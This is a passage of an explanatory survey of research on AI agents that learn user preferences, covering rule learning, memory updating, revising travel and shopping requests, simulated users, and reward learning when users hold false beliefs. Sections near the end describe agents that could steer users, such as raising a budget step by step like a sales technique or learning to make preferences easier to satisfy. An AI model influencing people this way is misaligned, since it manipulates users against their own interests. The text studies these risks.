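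One participant said that she always wanted cold drinks, preferred them plain or lightly sweet, and avoided caffeine after 2 pm. CLIPR generated the rules "Always serve drinks cold" and "Avoid caffeinated drinks after lunch; morning is fine". The second rule is shorter than a transcript and easy to check, but it changes her cutoff from 2 pm to lunch. If she finishes lunch at 1 pm, an assistant following the rule would not serve her a coffee at 1:30, though she would have accepted one. She would have to read the rule to correct it.

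CLIPR can also revise its rules. The user accepts each decision or names the one she wanted, and the agent records its accuracy over batches of decisions. It starts a review when the latest batch falls below the average by more than a set amount, which was 1.5 standard deviations in most of the tests. Suppose five batches score 80%, 90%, 80%, 90% and 60%. The average is 80% and the standard deviation is about 11 points, so the last batch, 20 points below average, prompts a review. The language model then judges whether the rules caused the drop. If it concludes that they did, it asks the user a question and drafts a revision. CLIPR adopts the new rules only if they do at least as well as the old ones on decisions the user has already judged.

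This check guards against confusing answers. When a simulated user deliberately contradicted her own preferences, CLIPR adopted only 8 of the 33 revisions the language models proposed. However, the trigger reacts to a fall in accuracy, so after the first review, rules that stay wrong half the time may never prompt another question.

Hyk and Saisubramanian compared CLIPR with eight other methods on ambiguous household requests. The table shows how often some of these methods chose the preferred response, averaged over four language models.

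| Method | Kitchen tasks | Tidying | Fetching objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPR | 83.3% | 47.8% | 67.1% |
| Examples with the right answers | 82.8% | 38.1% | 27.4% |
| CIPHER (learns from each correction) | 72.8% | 44.4% | 57.7% |
| GATE | 64.0% | 33.8% | 60.3% |
| No information about the user | 50.3% | 28.0% | 30.8% |

CLIPR had the highest average in all three, although its lead in tidying is small compared with the variation between language models. It also made up to 96% fewer language model calls than CIPHER. Rules written by one model often worked for another, which suggests that they describe the user rather than one model's tendencies.

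Thirty people aged 18 to 30 then used CLIPR, GATE and CIPHER for kitchen decisions. In situations like those in the examples, CLIPR chose correctly 84.0% of the time and GATE 69.5%. In unfamiliar situations, such as those with new objects or social occasions, CLIPR scored 87.3% and GATE 85.3%, a difference that was not significant. Participants rated CLIPR as less effort and less frustrating, and 96.7% agreed that its rules described their preferences accurately. The study gives good evidence for using rules in familiar situations, but it does not show that rules generalize to new situations better than a transcript does.

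CLIPR asks few questions, but it still needs someone to judge every decision. In the main tests, a program judged the decisions against an answer key. At home, a user may not bother to tell the agent that the drink was fine.

### When preferences change

Hyk and Saisubramanian assume that preferences stay the same. Suppose a user who liked cheese omelettes becomes a vegan. The agent's rule about cheese is now wrong, but CLIPR would still count the decisions she approved last month in favour of that rule when comparing it with a new one.

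*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk et al., 2026) describes PAHF, a system in which the agent searches its notes on the user before acting. If the notes don't settle what the user wants, the agent asks, stores the answer and then acts. If the user then corrects it, a language model decides whether the correction contains a preference worth keeping. If so, the agent rewrites the most similar note, or adds a new one if no existing note is similar enough.

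In their example, Kate tells the agent that her favourite drink is Coke. The next day she is sleepy, and it brings her a Coke without asking. She explains that she prefers tea when she is sleepy, and the agent records this. Later it brings her tea, but by now she prefers coffee. Both times, the agent's notes seem to cover the situation, so it does not ask, and only her correction reveals the mistake.

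Liang and colleagues prove limits on how many mistakes such an agent makes. Suppose it chooses between two breakfast dishes on each of 100 mornings, and the user changes her mind once, on a morning equally likely to be any of the hundred. An agent that never uses corrections cannot tell when the change came, so it will make at least 25 mistakes on average. Over 1,000 mornings, it will make at least 250. An agent that updates its notes after the first correction makes one mistake in either case.

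Questions reduce a different kind of mistake. Suppose the notes don't settle what she wants on 40 of the 100 mornings, and that guessing would be wrong half the time. The agent would make 20 mistakes. A well-chosen question with four possible answers cuts the remaining chance of error to a quarter or less, and a second question cuts it to a sixteenth, which leaves at most 2.5 mistakes on those mornings. With both kinds of feedback, the expected total is at most about

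K + γT ÷ mᵏ,

where K is the number of times she changes her mind, T is the number of mornings, γ is the share of them on which the agent is unsure, and k is the number of questions it asks, each with m possible answers. Here that comes to 1 + 40 ÷ 16 = 3.5 mistakes.

These limits assume that she answers truthfully, that every question splits the possibilities evenly, and that one correction tells the agent everything it needs. "No cheese" meets the last condition only if it is clear what she wants instead. The proof also assumes that the agent asks nothing while it is certain of its notes. An agent that trusted its notes less as they aged could ask from time to time whether she still liked cheese, and might discover the change before making the omelette. It would also ask some unnecessary questions.

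The experiments had four phases. Agents first learned simulated users' preferences with feedback, then were tested without it. The researchers then changed the preferences, and the agents learned and were tested again. In the household version, 40 users asked the agent to fetch things or put them away. In the shopping version, 20 users asked it to buy one of three products or none. The agents could ask at most one question per task.

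| Agent | Household, before change | Household, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

The household results fit the theory. After the change, the agent that relied on questions did worse than one with no memory. It was confident in its old notes, so it rarely asked. The shopping results fit less well, because the same agent's score rose from 34.4% to 56.0% after the change. Outdated notes evidently did less harm there, even though the agent had no corrections to replace them.

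By the time of the tests, the agents had learned mostly from corrections. Adding questions raised the score by 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points. The main benefit of questions came during learning, when the agents that asked made fewer mistakes on their first attempts. Avoiding those mistakes matters more when a correction would come too late, as when an agent puts a metal bowl in the microwave, than when the user can send back the wrong drink.

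The simulated users were easier to learn from than most people would be. They corrected the agent's mistakes reliably, and Liang and colleagues note that PAHF has no way to deal with a user who gives a mistaken correction. The household users also reversed their preferences all at once. One who had wanted herbal tea when drowsy switched to an energy drink, and one who had stored things on high shelves switched to low ones. If someone changes only one habit, the agent has to work out which of its other notes still hold. A remark such as "no cheese today" may apply only to that day.

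## Travel and shopping requests that exclude plans the user would accept

A traveller asks an agent to plan a trip with restaurants rated at least 3.8. She would gladly eat at one rated 3.3 if it cost less than half as much, but she can't say so in advance because she doesn't know what restaurants at her destination charge. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a request like this to introduce ReSHAPE, a test in which an agent revises the user's request before a planner acts on it.

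This request excludes plans the user would accept, whereas most requests in the earlier cases allowed plans the user would reject. The request is skewed because she chose the cutoff without fully knowing what was available, and a planner that follows it exactly will always miss the cheap restaurants.

### Cutoffs and trade-offs

People usually state requirements as a separate cutoff for each attribute, so a restaurant rated below the cutoff is excluded whatever its price. But when people judge a whole plan, a strength in one attribute can make up for a weakness in another. Zhang and colleagues credit this point to *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), by the decision theorists Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa. Such trade-offs are also why decision analysts have people compare specific alternatives instead of asking them in the abstract how much one attribute is worth in terms of another.

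An agent can add the traveller's exception to her request by writing a trade-off:

rating at least 3.8, or (rating at least 3.3 and meals under $30).

The general form is cᵢ ∨ (cᵢ⁻ ∧ cⱼ), where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". The original condition is cᵢ, a weaker version of it is cᵢ⁻, and cⱼ is a compensating condition on a different attribute. Lowering the cutoff to 3.3 without adding cⱼ would also let in expensive restaurants with mediocre ratings.

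### Scoring a revised request

Some parts of a request are fixed, such as the destination, the dates and the number of travellers. Zhang and colleagues call a complete plan legal if it meets these fixed requirements. The search space contains the legal plans that also meet the conditions in the specification. The acceptable plans are the legal plans the user would take. A good revision of the specification makes the search space match the acceptable plans as closely as possible.

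Suppose a plan is a single dinner and the town has seven restaurants. For this traveller, a restaurant rated 3.8 that charges $50 is worth 0 points. Each extra tenth of a star adds 2 points, and each dollar saved adds 1. She accepts any restaurant that is at most 5 points worse than the best one her request allows. The best one allowed is restaurant A, worth 5 points, so her threshold for accepting a restaurant is 0 points.

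| Restaurant | Rating | Price | Value | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.4 | $57 | 5 | Yes |
| B | 3.9 | $60 | −8 | No |
| C | 3.5 | $25 | 19 | Yes |
| D | 3.3 | $20 | 20 | Yes |
| E | 3.0 | $22 | 12 | Yes |
| F | 3.3 | $56 | −16 | No |
| G | 2.0 | $60 | −46 | No |

No pair of rating and price cutoffs separates the acceptable restaurants from the rest. To include both A and E, the agent would have to allow prices up to $57 and ratings down to 3.0, which would also include F, an unacceptable restaurant.

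Recall measures how much of what the user would accept is in the search space, and precision measures how much of the search space she would accept. Zhang and colleagues weight each plan by its distance from the threshold, because a user hardly minds whether the agent gets a borderline plan right. So

recall = weight of acceptable plans in the search space ÷ weight of all acceptable plans

precision = weight of acceptable plans in the search space ÷ weight of all plans in the search space.

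The four acceptable restaurants have a total weight of 56. The original request allows A, which is acceptable and has a weight of 5, and B, which is not acceptable and has a weight of 8. Its recall is 5 ÷ 56, or 9%, and its precision is 5 ÷ 13, or 38%. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), is high only when both precision and recall are high.

| Specification | Search space | Precision | Recall | F1 |
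|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating at least 3.8 | A, B | 38% | 9% | 14% |
| Rating at least 3.3 | A, B, C, D, F | 65% | 79% | 71% |
| The trade-off | A, B, C, D | 85% | 79% | 81% |
| No conditions | All seven | 44% | 100% | 62% |

An agent that drops all the conditions does fairly well here because more than half the restaurants are acceptable. But in the ReSHAPE travel problems, the user would accept a median of only 0.06% of legal plans, so an agent that ignored the request and picked a plan at random would have almost no chance of picking a good one.

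### How the hidden user is built

Zhang and colleagues created their problems from two benchmarks, TravelPlanner for trips and DeepPlanning for shopping. For each request, their program looks for a trade-off that the available options offer, such as lower ratings in exchange for much cheaper meals. It then creates a simulated user who would accept that trade-off but hasn't mentioned it. It keeps the problem only if the trade-off leads to a clearly better plan and works better than simpler revisions, such as raising the budget. This left 88 travel problems and 87 shopping problems.

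Each user has six preferences, which the agent cannot see. A program uses them to calculate the value of any plan in four steps.

1. It scores each option on each preference by how far it exceeds or falls short of what the user expects. If a restaurant is cheaper than 90% of the others and she expects a mid-priced meal, it scores 10 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 4.
2. Within each category, such as restaurants or hotels, it averages the scores over the options in the plan. Preferences of low, medium and high importance have weights of 1, 2 and 3.
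3. It combines the categories according to their importance and scales the result to lie between −1 and 1.
4. It subtracts a penalty for going over budget. Overspending by a tenth costs almost nothing, overspending by half costs 0.2, and spending double costs 1.

The user accepts a plan if its value is no more than 0.05 below that of the best plan her original request allows, unless the plan violates a deal-breaker. One condition in the request is a deal-breaker, and the agent does not know which one.

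The agent can ask for feedback up to ten times. Each time, it can either ask about a single attribute (which direction the user prefers or how much it matters to her) or show her a complete plan. Another language model, which never sees her preferences, puts her verdict on the plan into words and can mention at most one thing she liked or disliked.

The median travel problem has about 12 trillion legal plans, too many to list. The program can still calculate recall and precision exactly because a plan's value is a sum over categories. It counts how many choices of restaurants, hotels and so on produce each score and cost, then combines the counts.

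This design makes two assumptions that seem doubtful for real people. The user's threshold depends on the best plan her request allows, even though she may never have seen that plan. She also states a condition on something she cares little about and leaves out something she cares about more. People probably do this sometimes, but the benchmark does not show how often.

### A trip to Savannah

One of the travel problems shows how asking questions can fail. Two people want a three-day trip from Newark to Savannah for at most $1,400, with lodging rated at least 3.0 and restaurants that list no more than two cuisines on average. The simulated user cares a lot about meal costs, which her request does not mention, and little about the number of cuisines.

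The user would accept 51,915 of the 7.4 million legal trips. Her request allows only 20 trips, 7 of which she would accept, and a planner using Gemini 3.6 Flash failed to find any of the 20. Zhang and colleagues then gave the same planner a reference specification that allows up to six cuisines if meals for two average at most $56. This specification allows 2,680 trips, 81% of which she would accept, and the planner found one of the acceptable trips.

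An agent that could only ask questions asked all ten it was allowed and left the request unchanged. When it asked about the number of cuisines, the user truthfully said she generally preferred less variety, but her answer did not reveal that she would accept more variety if the meals were cheaper.

Another agent showed her trips that her request excluded. She accepted one whose restaurants averaged three cuisines, so the agent raised the cuisine limit to three. After showing her ten trips, it had raised the limit to four and the budget to $1,538. The search space then contained 47,420 trips, 41% of them acceptable to her, and the planner found an acceptable one that cost $1,514.

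### Showing plans and asking questions

Zhang and colleagues analysed 5,800 revised specifications. About 1,900 were the final versions from ordinary agents, which could use feedback without restriction. The rest were recorded from four restricted agents as they received feedback. The table compares the ordinary agent with the highest F1 to three fixed specifications on the travel problems. The last column shows how often the same planner found an acceptable trip with each specification.

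| Specification | Precision | Recall | F1 | Acceptable trip found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.5% | 100% | 0.8% | 8% |
| Original request | 12.5% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 12% |
| Best agent (Kimi K3) | 25.9% | 31.6% | 14.0% | 44% |
| Reference with one trade-off | 26.5% | 53.8% | 21.5% | 55% |

The F1 figures are averages over trips, so they don't follow from the average precision and recall.

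Adding one trade-off to the travel requests made Gemini succeed 4.6 times as often, but this was the largest improvement in the four comparisons. With GPT-6 Luna, the success rate on the same trips rose from 14% to 47%. In shopping, it rose from 26% to 38% with Gemini and from 22% to 57% with Luna. Part of the improvement comes from how Zhang and colleagues chose the problems, since they kept only those in which the trade-off helped. The results therefore show that omitting a trade-off can greatly lower the success rate, but not how much ordinary requests would improve.

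The ordinary agents were about as precise as the reference specification but had much lower recall. They allowed at most 32% of the acceptable trips by weight, and at most 13% in shopping. They used three quarters of their actions to ask questions or check plans on their own, and only a tenth to show plans to the user.

The four restricted agents used the same model and had the same limit of ten units, although one could not consult the user. The table shows their results with two language models, and its last row gives the range for ordinary agents using the same models.

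| What the agent does | Gemini 3.6 Flash, F1 | Acceptable trip found | Claude Sonnet 4.6, F1 | Acceptable trip found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about preferences | 5.3% | 22% | 2.6% | 14% |
| Revises without the user | 3.5% | 19% | 5.1% | 19% |
| Shows one excluded plan at a time | 15.0% | 35% | 13.8% | 39% |
| Shows pairs of plans to test a trade-off | 12.3% | 26% | 12.1% | 32% |
| Chooses freely | 8.2–9.3% | 31–36% | 7.8–12.1% | 43–47% |

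Showing one plan at a time beat asking questions by 9.7 points of F1 with Gemini and 11.2 with Claude, but it did not lead to more acceptable trips than letting the agent choose freely. Agents that showed plans kept many more acceptable trips in the search space, but they also kept more bad ones, and a planner needs only one good trip. Recall, the share of acceptable trips kept in the search space, matters most at the start, when the space contains almost nothing the user would accept. A single reaction to a shown plan doubled the planner's original success rate, and success stopped rising after about four reactions. By then, excluding trips the user disliked would have helped more.

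Showing the user pairs of plans was meant to help by revealing which trade-offs she would make. However, the Gemini agent found a trade-off between two attributes that mattered to her in only 28 of the 88 problems. In those 28, its average F1 was 20.1%, close to the reference specification's 23.7%.

The comparison is unfair to questions in two ways. The agent could ask only about the direction or importance of a single attribute, so it could not ask the traveller whether she would eat at a restaurant rated 3.3 for half the price. GATE, the interview method in the previous case, lets a language model ask about made-up examples like this. The budget also counts a short question and a full itinerary as equal work, although a three-day itinerary takes much longer to read. The results are good evidence that reactions to whole plans reveal trade-offs that simple questions miss, but a better questioner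 might close much of the gap.

### Would people accept the same trade-offs?

Zhang and colleagues tested the simulated user's judgments with 20 students. Each student read six traveller descriptions and, for each, chose between two plans, only one of which met the original request. In half the cases, the plan outside the request offered the trade-off that the simulated user would accept. In the other half, it was a decoy that compensated with something the traveller did not care about.

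The students chose the plan outside the request 70% of the time when it offered the real trade-off and 18% of the time when it was a decoy. Ten students judged each version of each case. Most of them agreed with the simulated user in 11 of the 12 versions, and they split evenly in the other. Individual choices matched the simulated user's 76% of the time. Because the students disagreed with one another, no simulated user that gave a fixed answer to each version could have matched more of their choices.

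This supports the way the program weighs preferences, but the students were shown those preferences and were choosing for someone else. Zhang and colleagues had also picked the six cases because the trade-off was easy to see from a short description. The study does not test whether real travellers leave such trade-offs out of their own requests, or how they would respond to ten itineraries in a row.

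### Preferences that are impossible or not yet formed

The traveller in ReSHAPE can always get an acceptable trip, and she would give the same verdict on a plan whenever she saw it. *ACCORD* (2026) describes a benchmark with two further difficulties, in which what the user wants is unavailable or she does not yet know that she wants it. It divides preferences into four types, which it calls preference dynamics:

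- **Hard underspecification:** The user has a firm preference that she hasn't mentioned, such as her shoe size. The agent has to ask about it.
- **Soft underspecification:** She has a preference that she hasn't mentioned but would partly give up. The agent gets partial credit if it fails to satisfy it.
- **Unachievable preference:** Nothing available satisfies what she wants, such as a colour that is out of stock. The agent has to tell her and agree on an alternative.
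- **Triggered preference:** She forms the preference only after the agent mentions something relevant. For example, she may never have heard of carbon-fibre plates in running shoes, but want them once the agent shows her a pair that has them.

The benchmark has 100 shopping tasks, with over a million products to search, and 100 travel tasks that each require two to four bookings. GPT-5.1 simulates the user, following written rules about when to reveal each preference. The table shows the range of scores for five language models from 2024 and 2025, where 100% means the agent fully satisfied every preference of that type.

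| Type of preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Hard underspecification | 71–80% | 66–88% |
| Soft underspecification | 87–93% | 78–95% |
| Unachievable | 61–82% | 42–61% |
| Triggered | 9–23% | 38–66% |

The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied every preference in 26% of the shopping tasks and 21% of the travel tasks. The scores for soft preferences are inflated, because an agent got partial credit even when it ignored a soft preference completely.

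*ACCORD* calls triggered preferences the hardest type in both domains. The shopping results clearly support this, but in travel three of the five models did slightly or clearly better on triggered preferences than on unachievable ones. The number of options may explain the difference. The travel tasks have about 14 options per category, so the agent has a fair chance of mentioning the right feature or booking the right option by luck. In a store with over a million products, it may never come across the shoe with the carbon-fibre plate.

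Errors by the simulated user also contributed to the low scores on triggered preferences. When tested, it revealed such a preference at the right moment only 78% of the time in shopping and 75% in travel. In the other cases, the agent had mentioned the right feature but the simulated user did not state the preference.

The problem remained in a version of the test where the agents had to decide before every step whether they were unsure about the user's preferences, and ask her if they were. Claude's overall score barely changed. Llama 3.1 70B asked so many questions that the share of travel tasks it finished fell from 96% to 23%. Asking more questions is especially unhelpful for triggered preferences. The user cannot answer a question about a feature she has never heard of, so the agent has to show her something first.

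### How real travellers plan

For *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight travellers and nine professional travel agents. The travellers also tried two AI planning tools in 2024. The study offers a way to check whether simulated users have the right kinds of difficulty, though it did not test any.

One traveller knew roughly what sort of hotel she wanted but could not put it into search terms, so she preferred to browse. Another wanted a child-friendly restaurant and ruled one out only after reading a review that called it the noisiest the reviewer had been to. Some requests were unachievable. One professional's clients wanted to visit the Maldives but had only four days, much of which they would have spent on flights.

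Other wishes would be hard to express in ReSHAPE. One traveller who had said he was interested in museums complained when a tool gave him four museum visits in three days. Another liked energetic activities in the morning and quiet ones in the evening. These preferences concern how the parts of a trip fit together, but ReSHAPE scores each option separately and adds up the results, so a fourth museum is worth as much as the first. Zhang and colleagues need this simplification to count trillions of plans, and a preference for variety would make exact scoring much harder.

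The professionals also asked better questions than the agents in ReSHAPE could. One asked new clients about their most memorable trip. If they described an unusual meal in Paris, she concluded that food mattered to them. The simulated user has no past trips to describe, so an agent cannot learn the user's preferences this way.

Eight travellers and nine professionals are too few to show how common these habits are, and the travellers came from the researchers' own university community. The interviews are more useful for finding what the simulations leave out.

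### Whether simulated users behave like people

Larger studies have compared simulated users with people directly, mostly in customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users were more polite, gave more information at once and complained less. 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

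ReSHAPE and *ACCORD* avoid some of these problems by controlling what the user may reveal. In ReSHAPE, the language model only puts a decision into words, so it cannot agree to a trip out of politeness. But unlike a real user, it never gets tired or impatient. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), 40 people using a shopping assistant averaged about two turns of conversation per task. Many of them would probably give up on an agent that needed their reactions to ten itineraries. ReSHAPE's early gains are more encouraging, because a single reaction made a large difference.

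Zhou and colleagues also found that automatic scores often differed from participants' judgments. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark counted as failures to be successes. A simulated user that uses a formula to accept trips may likewise poorly predict whether a real traveller would be satisfied.

An agent's success rate can also depend on which language model plays the customer. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), it varied by up to 9 percentage points. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so an agent tuned to simulated users could serve some groups worse without the benchmark revealing it.

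Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks. For ReSHAPE, this would mean asking travellers to write their own requests, showing them plans that those requests exclude, and checking later whether they still prefer the new plans.

### When the options change what the user wants

Showing plans is risky as well as useful, because people often construct their preferences as they see the options. One traveller whom Sun and colleagues interviewed was planning a trip to Japan when she saw a picture of red maple leaves and began looking for places where the autumn colours would still be visible. The picture may have revealed an interest she already had or created a new one, and a different picture could have led to a different trip.

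Another traveller noticed that Gemini's recommendations left out a famous zoo at his destination that Google Search showed. He said he would never have known about the zoo if he had used only Gemini. He would then have had no reason to complain, so his satisfaction with the plan would not have revealed the omission.

The Savannah trip illustrates how the plans an agent shows could influence a real user. The agent first showed a trip costing $1,536, then one costing $1,396. A person might find the second price reasonable partly because she had just seen the first. The agent later showed a series of trips that gradually raised the budget from $1,400 to $1,538. The simulated user would have accepted the trips she approved from the start, but with a real traveller the same series could work like a sales technique, with each small increase making the next easier to accept.

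ReSHAPE cannot distinguish these two effects because its users never change their minds. *ACCORD* cannot either, because its triggered preferences, which are supposed to form during the conversation, are in the simulated user's instructions from the start. Showing the right product only lets the user mention them. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not settle how to measure a revision when the user's preferences change along the way.

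The problem is more serious if the agent benefits from the change. A travel company could program its agent to show expensive trips first, and every trip the user accepted would count as evidence that she was willing to pay more. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes one way to study this. Participants choose an eBook with help from a shopping assistant, which in some versions is told to persuade them, and then say whether they noticed bias in its recommendations.

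Even without such instructions, an agent may learn to influence people. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the MDP to cases in which the user's reward function can change and the agent's actions can affect it. Training methods that assume fixed preferences can then reward an agent for making the user easier to satisfy. The paper compares eight definitions of serving such a user well. Each either risks influence the user would not want or makes the agent too cautious.

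A travel agent program could reduce the risk by showing trips that differ in several ways instead of raising the price step by step. Before booking, it could also show the traveller her original request next to the revised one, so she can see that her budget has grown by $138.

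## An experiment on people who misjudge how the world works

A user helps plan a walk beside some cliffs. She wants the walker to reach a cookie in few steps without falling. The ground is firm, so the path along the edge is safe, but she believes the ground is slippery and chooses a long detour. An agent that knows the ground is firm may conclude that she likes long walks.

A person's false belief about the dynamics (the rules that determine what follows from each action) skews her feedback. Reward-learning researchers had often assumed that such beliefs affect feedback on plans with many steps. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) tested this assumption in a randomised trial with 211 people, reported in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*.

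### One goal, two beliefs

Participants helped a cartoon elf called Elfie plan a journey to a cookie. Each of the 20 maps was a grid of 6 by 12 tiles, with 12 to 25 holes that stood for cliffs. Elfie and the cookie were at opposite ends of the same row. Everyone had the same goal, to reach the cookie and avoid the cliffs. The trial had five steps.

1. Everyone saw pictures of two landscapes, one with dry grass and one with ice and snow. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to maps in one of the two styles.
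2. Participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on two plans, one beside the cliffs and one well away from them. They also drew some paths of their own. These answers served as a baseline.
3. Each participant read one of two messages, again at random. One described the tiles as safe and stable. The other described them as extremely slippery and sloping towards the cliffs. Both added that tiles away from the cliffs were always safe.
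4. Participants rated the plan beside the cliffs again, which showed what they now believed.
5. They gave feedback in three games, in random order, with five maps in each.

In the comparison game, participants chose between two paths, one planned for firm ground and one for slippery ground. In the correction game, they dragged points on an existing path to change it. In the third game, a variation on switching an agent off, they could place up to five obstacles in Elfie's way. Her plan stayed the same up to each obstacle and changed after it.

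To plan the paths, Shaheen and colleagues solved each map as two MDPs, one with firm ground and one with slippery ground. In both, the reward was −1 for a step, 10 for the cookie and −100 for a fall into a hole. On firm ground, every move succeeded. On slippery ground, Elfie had a one in three chance of sliding into a hole from a tile next to it.

The researchers then scored how cautious each participant's feedback was:

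score = (distance from the firm-ground paths + 125 − distance from the slippery-ground paths) ÷ 2.

A program measured the distance between two paths by matching up their points. The constant 125 is the distance between a straight path and one that follows the edge of the map. Someone whose choices were on average 80 away from the firm-ground paths and 30 away from the slippery-ground paths would score 87.5. If the two distances were swapped, the score would be 37.5.

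Participants never saw Elfie walk, because watching her slip or stay upright could have changed their beliefs partway through. As a result, neither message was true or false. But the two groups held opposite beliefs about the same maps, so in any real version of the task, one group would have based its feedback on a mistaken belief.

### How much of the effect went through beliefs

People who read the safe message gave less cautious feedback than people who read the danger message. Causal mediation analysis estimates how much of that difference came from a change in belief. It uses two links:

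- a is the effect of the safe message, compared with the danger message, on how risky people thought the plan beside the cliffs was.
- b is the difference in feedback that goes with a higher risk rating among people who read the same message.

The product a × b is the indirect effect, the part that passes through belief. The rest is the direct effect. The table gives both in standard deviations, which measure how much people's ratings and scores vary.

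| | Grassy maps | Icy maps |
|---|---|---|
| Message to perceived risk (a) | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Perceived risk to feedback (b) | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect (a × b) | −0.593 | −0.327 |
| 95% interval for the indirect effect | −0.920 to −0.292 | −0.547 to −0.149 |
| Direct effect | −0.475 | −0.662 |

On the grassy maps, the safe message made people see much less risk, and this was associated with feedback 0.593 standard deviations less cautious. The effect was smaller on the icy maps, but the interval for each landscape excludes zero. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance, since its interval, −0.641 to 0.102, includes zero.

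Belief mediated only part of the message's total effect, about 56% on the grassy maps and 33% on the icy ones. The rest was a direct effect of the message. Some of this direct effect may also come from belief, because a single five-point rating is a crude measure of what someone thinks about a whole map. Some may come from people obeying the message. Shaheen and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the ground instead of telling people what to do, but one message began with "Relax" and the other with "BE CAREFUL!", which sound like advice on how to play.

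The second link is also less certain than the first, because the researchers randomised the message but could not randomise what people believed after reading it. A cautious person might both rate the risk higher and prefer longer paths than someone else who read the same message. Adjusting for people's baseline answers corrects for some of this, but probably not all. The trial is strong evidence that telling people about the ground changes their feedback, but weaker evidence about how much of that change is due to changed beliefs.

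The experiment detected no difference in the effects between the three games. The effects may still have differed, but the result gives no reason to expect that an agent could avoid the problem by asking for corrections instead of comparisons.

About 81% of participants were undergraduates, 97% had ties to Arizona State University, and the average age was 20. The messages described two extremes in a simple grid world. People's misconceptions about a real task such as driving are likely to be subtler, and a short message may not shift them as easily.

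### What an agent would infer

The researchers did not train an agent on this feedback, but a small example with their rewards shows what could go wrong. Elfie can take a direct path of 11 steps or a detour of 15. The sixth tile of the direct path is next to a hole, while the detour stays away from every hole. The example leaves out the study's discount on later rewards.

On firm ground, the direct path is worth 10 − 11 = −1 and the detour 10 − 15 = −5. A user who believes the ground is slippery expects a one in three chance that Elfie falls after six steps, for a total of −106. To her, the direct path is worth

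1/3 × (−106) + 2/3 × (−1) = −36.

The detour is still worth −5, so it is the sensible choice given what she believes. She should choose it whenever she thinks the chance of slipping is above 4 ÷ 105, or about 4%, so even a mild misconception is enough to change her feedback in this example.

An agent that knows the ground is firm, and assumes that she knows it too, can explain her detour only with the three numbers in its reward function. The penalty for falling can't explain it, because nobody slips on firm ground, and neither can the value of the cookie, because both paths lead to it. That leaves the value of a step, so the agent infers that she likes walking.

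Suppose the agent initially thinks there is a 99% chance that a step is worth −1 to her and a 1% chance that it is worth +1. With β = 0.5, each detour multiplies the odds that she likes walking by about 7, much as each drive along the ring road raised the odds that the driver disliked tolls.

| Detours she has chosen | Probability that she likes walking |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 7% |
| 2 | 36% |
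| 3 | 80% |
| 5 | 99.6% |

The five choices in one game are enough to make the agent almost certain of something false. It would then take long paths even on a map without holes. If each step is worth +1 and there is no time limit, its best plan is to keep Elfie walking and never reach the cookie.

Even unlimited feedback would not correct the error. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) summarise a mathematical analysis of agents that infer rewards from behaviour. They asked when such an agent, given infinite data but wrong assumptions about people, still learns a reward function that leads to the right policies. An agent that assumed people were noisily rational could do so despite moderate errors of some kinds. But if the dynamics were wrong, it could not do so under that model or either of the two other standard models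 of behaviour.

The user might correct her belief if she saw Elfie walk safely along an edge. However, a user who fears the edge will probably stop Elfie before it gets there, so she never sees the evidence. Shaheen and colleagues also cite research on risk suggesting that people often keep their beliefs when the evidence contradicts them.

### When the error enters the agent's model of the world

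So far, the agent knew that the ground was firm. If it also has to learn the dynamics from the user, it can pick up her false belief.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) developed a method that learns rewards and dynamics from the same demonstrations. They tested it on maps of open ground and forest, made from satellite images. A move succeeded 80% of the time on open ground and 30% of the time in the forest, so a simulated expert had to weigh shortcuts through the trees against longer paths around them.

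An agent that watches such an expert may see few moves in the forest, which makes it hard to learn what happens there. But if the expert keeps going around the trees, those detours are evidence that the forest is hard to cross. The method uses both this evidence and the observed moves. It learned more accurate dynamics than two other methods that relied only on observed moves, and it needed fewer demonstrations.

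This works well when the expert is right. The general version of the method separates the dynamics the expert believes in from the true ones, but Herman and colleagues set the two equal in their test. If Elfie's user taught the tested version, her detours would be evidence that the cliff edges are slippery, and her demonstrations include no successful steps along an edge as evidence against this. Her false belief would therefore have the most influence on what the agent learns about the edges, where it has no data of its own.

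The same detours can lead to three different conclusions, depending on what the agent assumes.

| What the agent assumes | What it learns from the detours | What it does next |
|---|---|---|
| The ground is firm, and she knows it | She likes long walks | Takes long paths everywhere |
| She is right about the ground | Cliff edges are slippery | Avoids edges, even for other users |
| The ground is firm, but she may not know it | She thinks cliff edges are slippery | Takes the direct path, or tells her about the ground |

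The second error may be the hardest to notice, because an agent that avoids the cliffs is doing exactly what its user thinks it should. An agent that wanders around an empty map, by contrast, will soon annoy her.

### Inferring the user's beliefs separately

In *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, Gong and Zhang (2020) developed a method that fits the last row of the table. It uses the user's ratings of a robot's behavior to infer her rewards and her beliefs about the dynamics separately.

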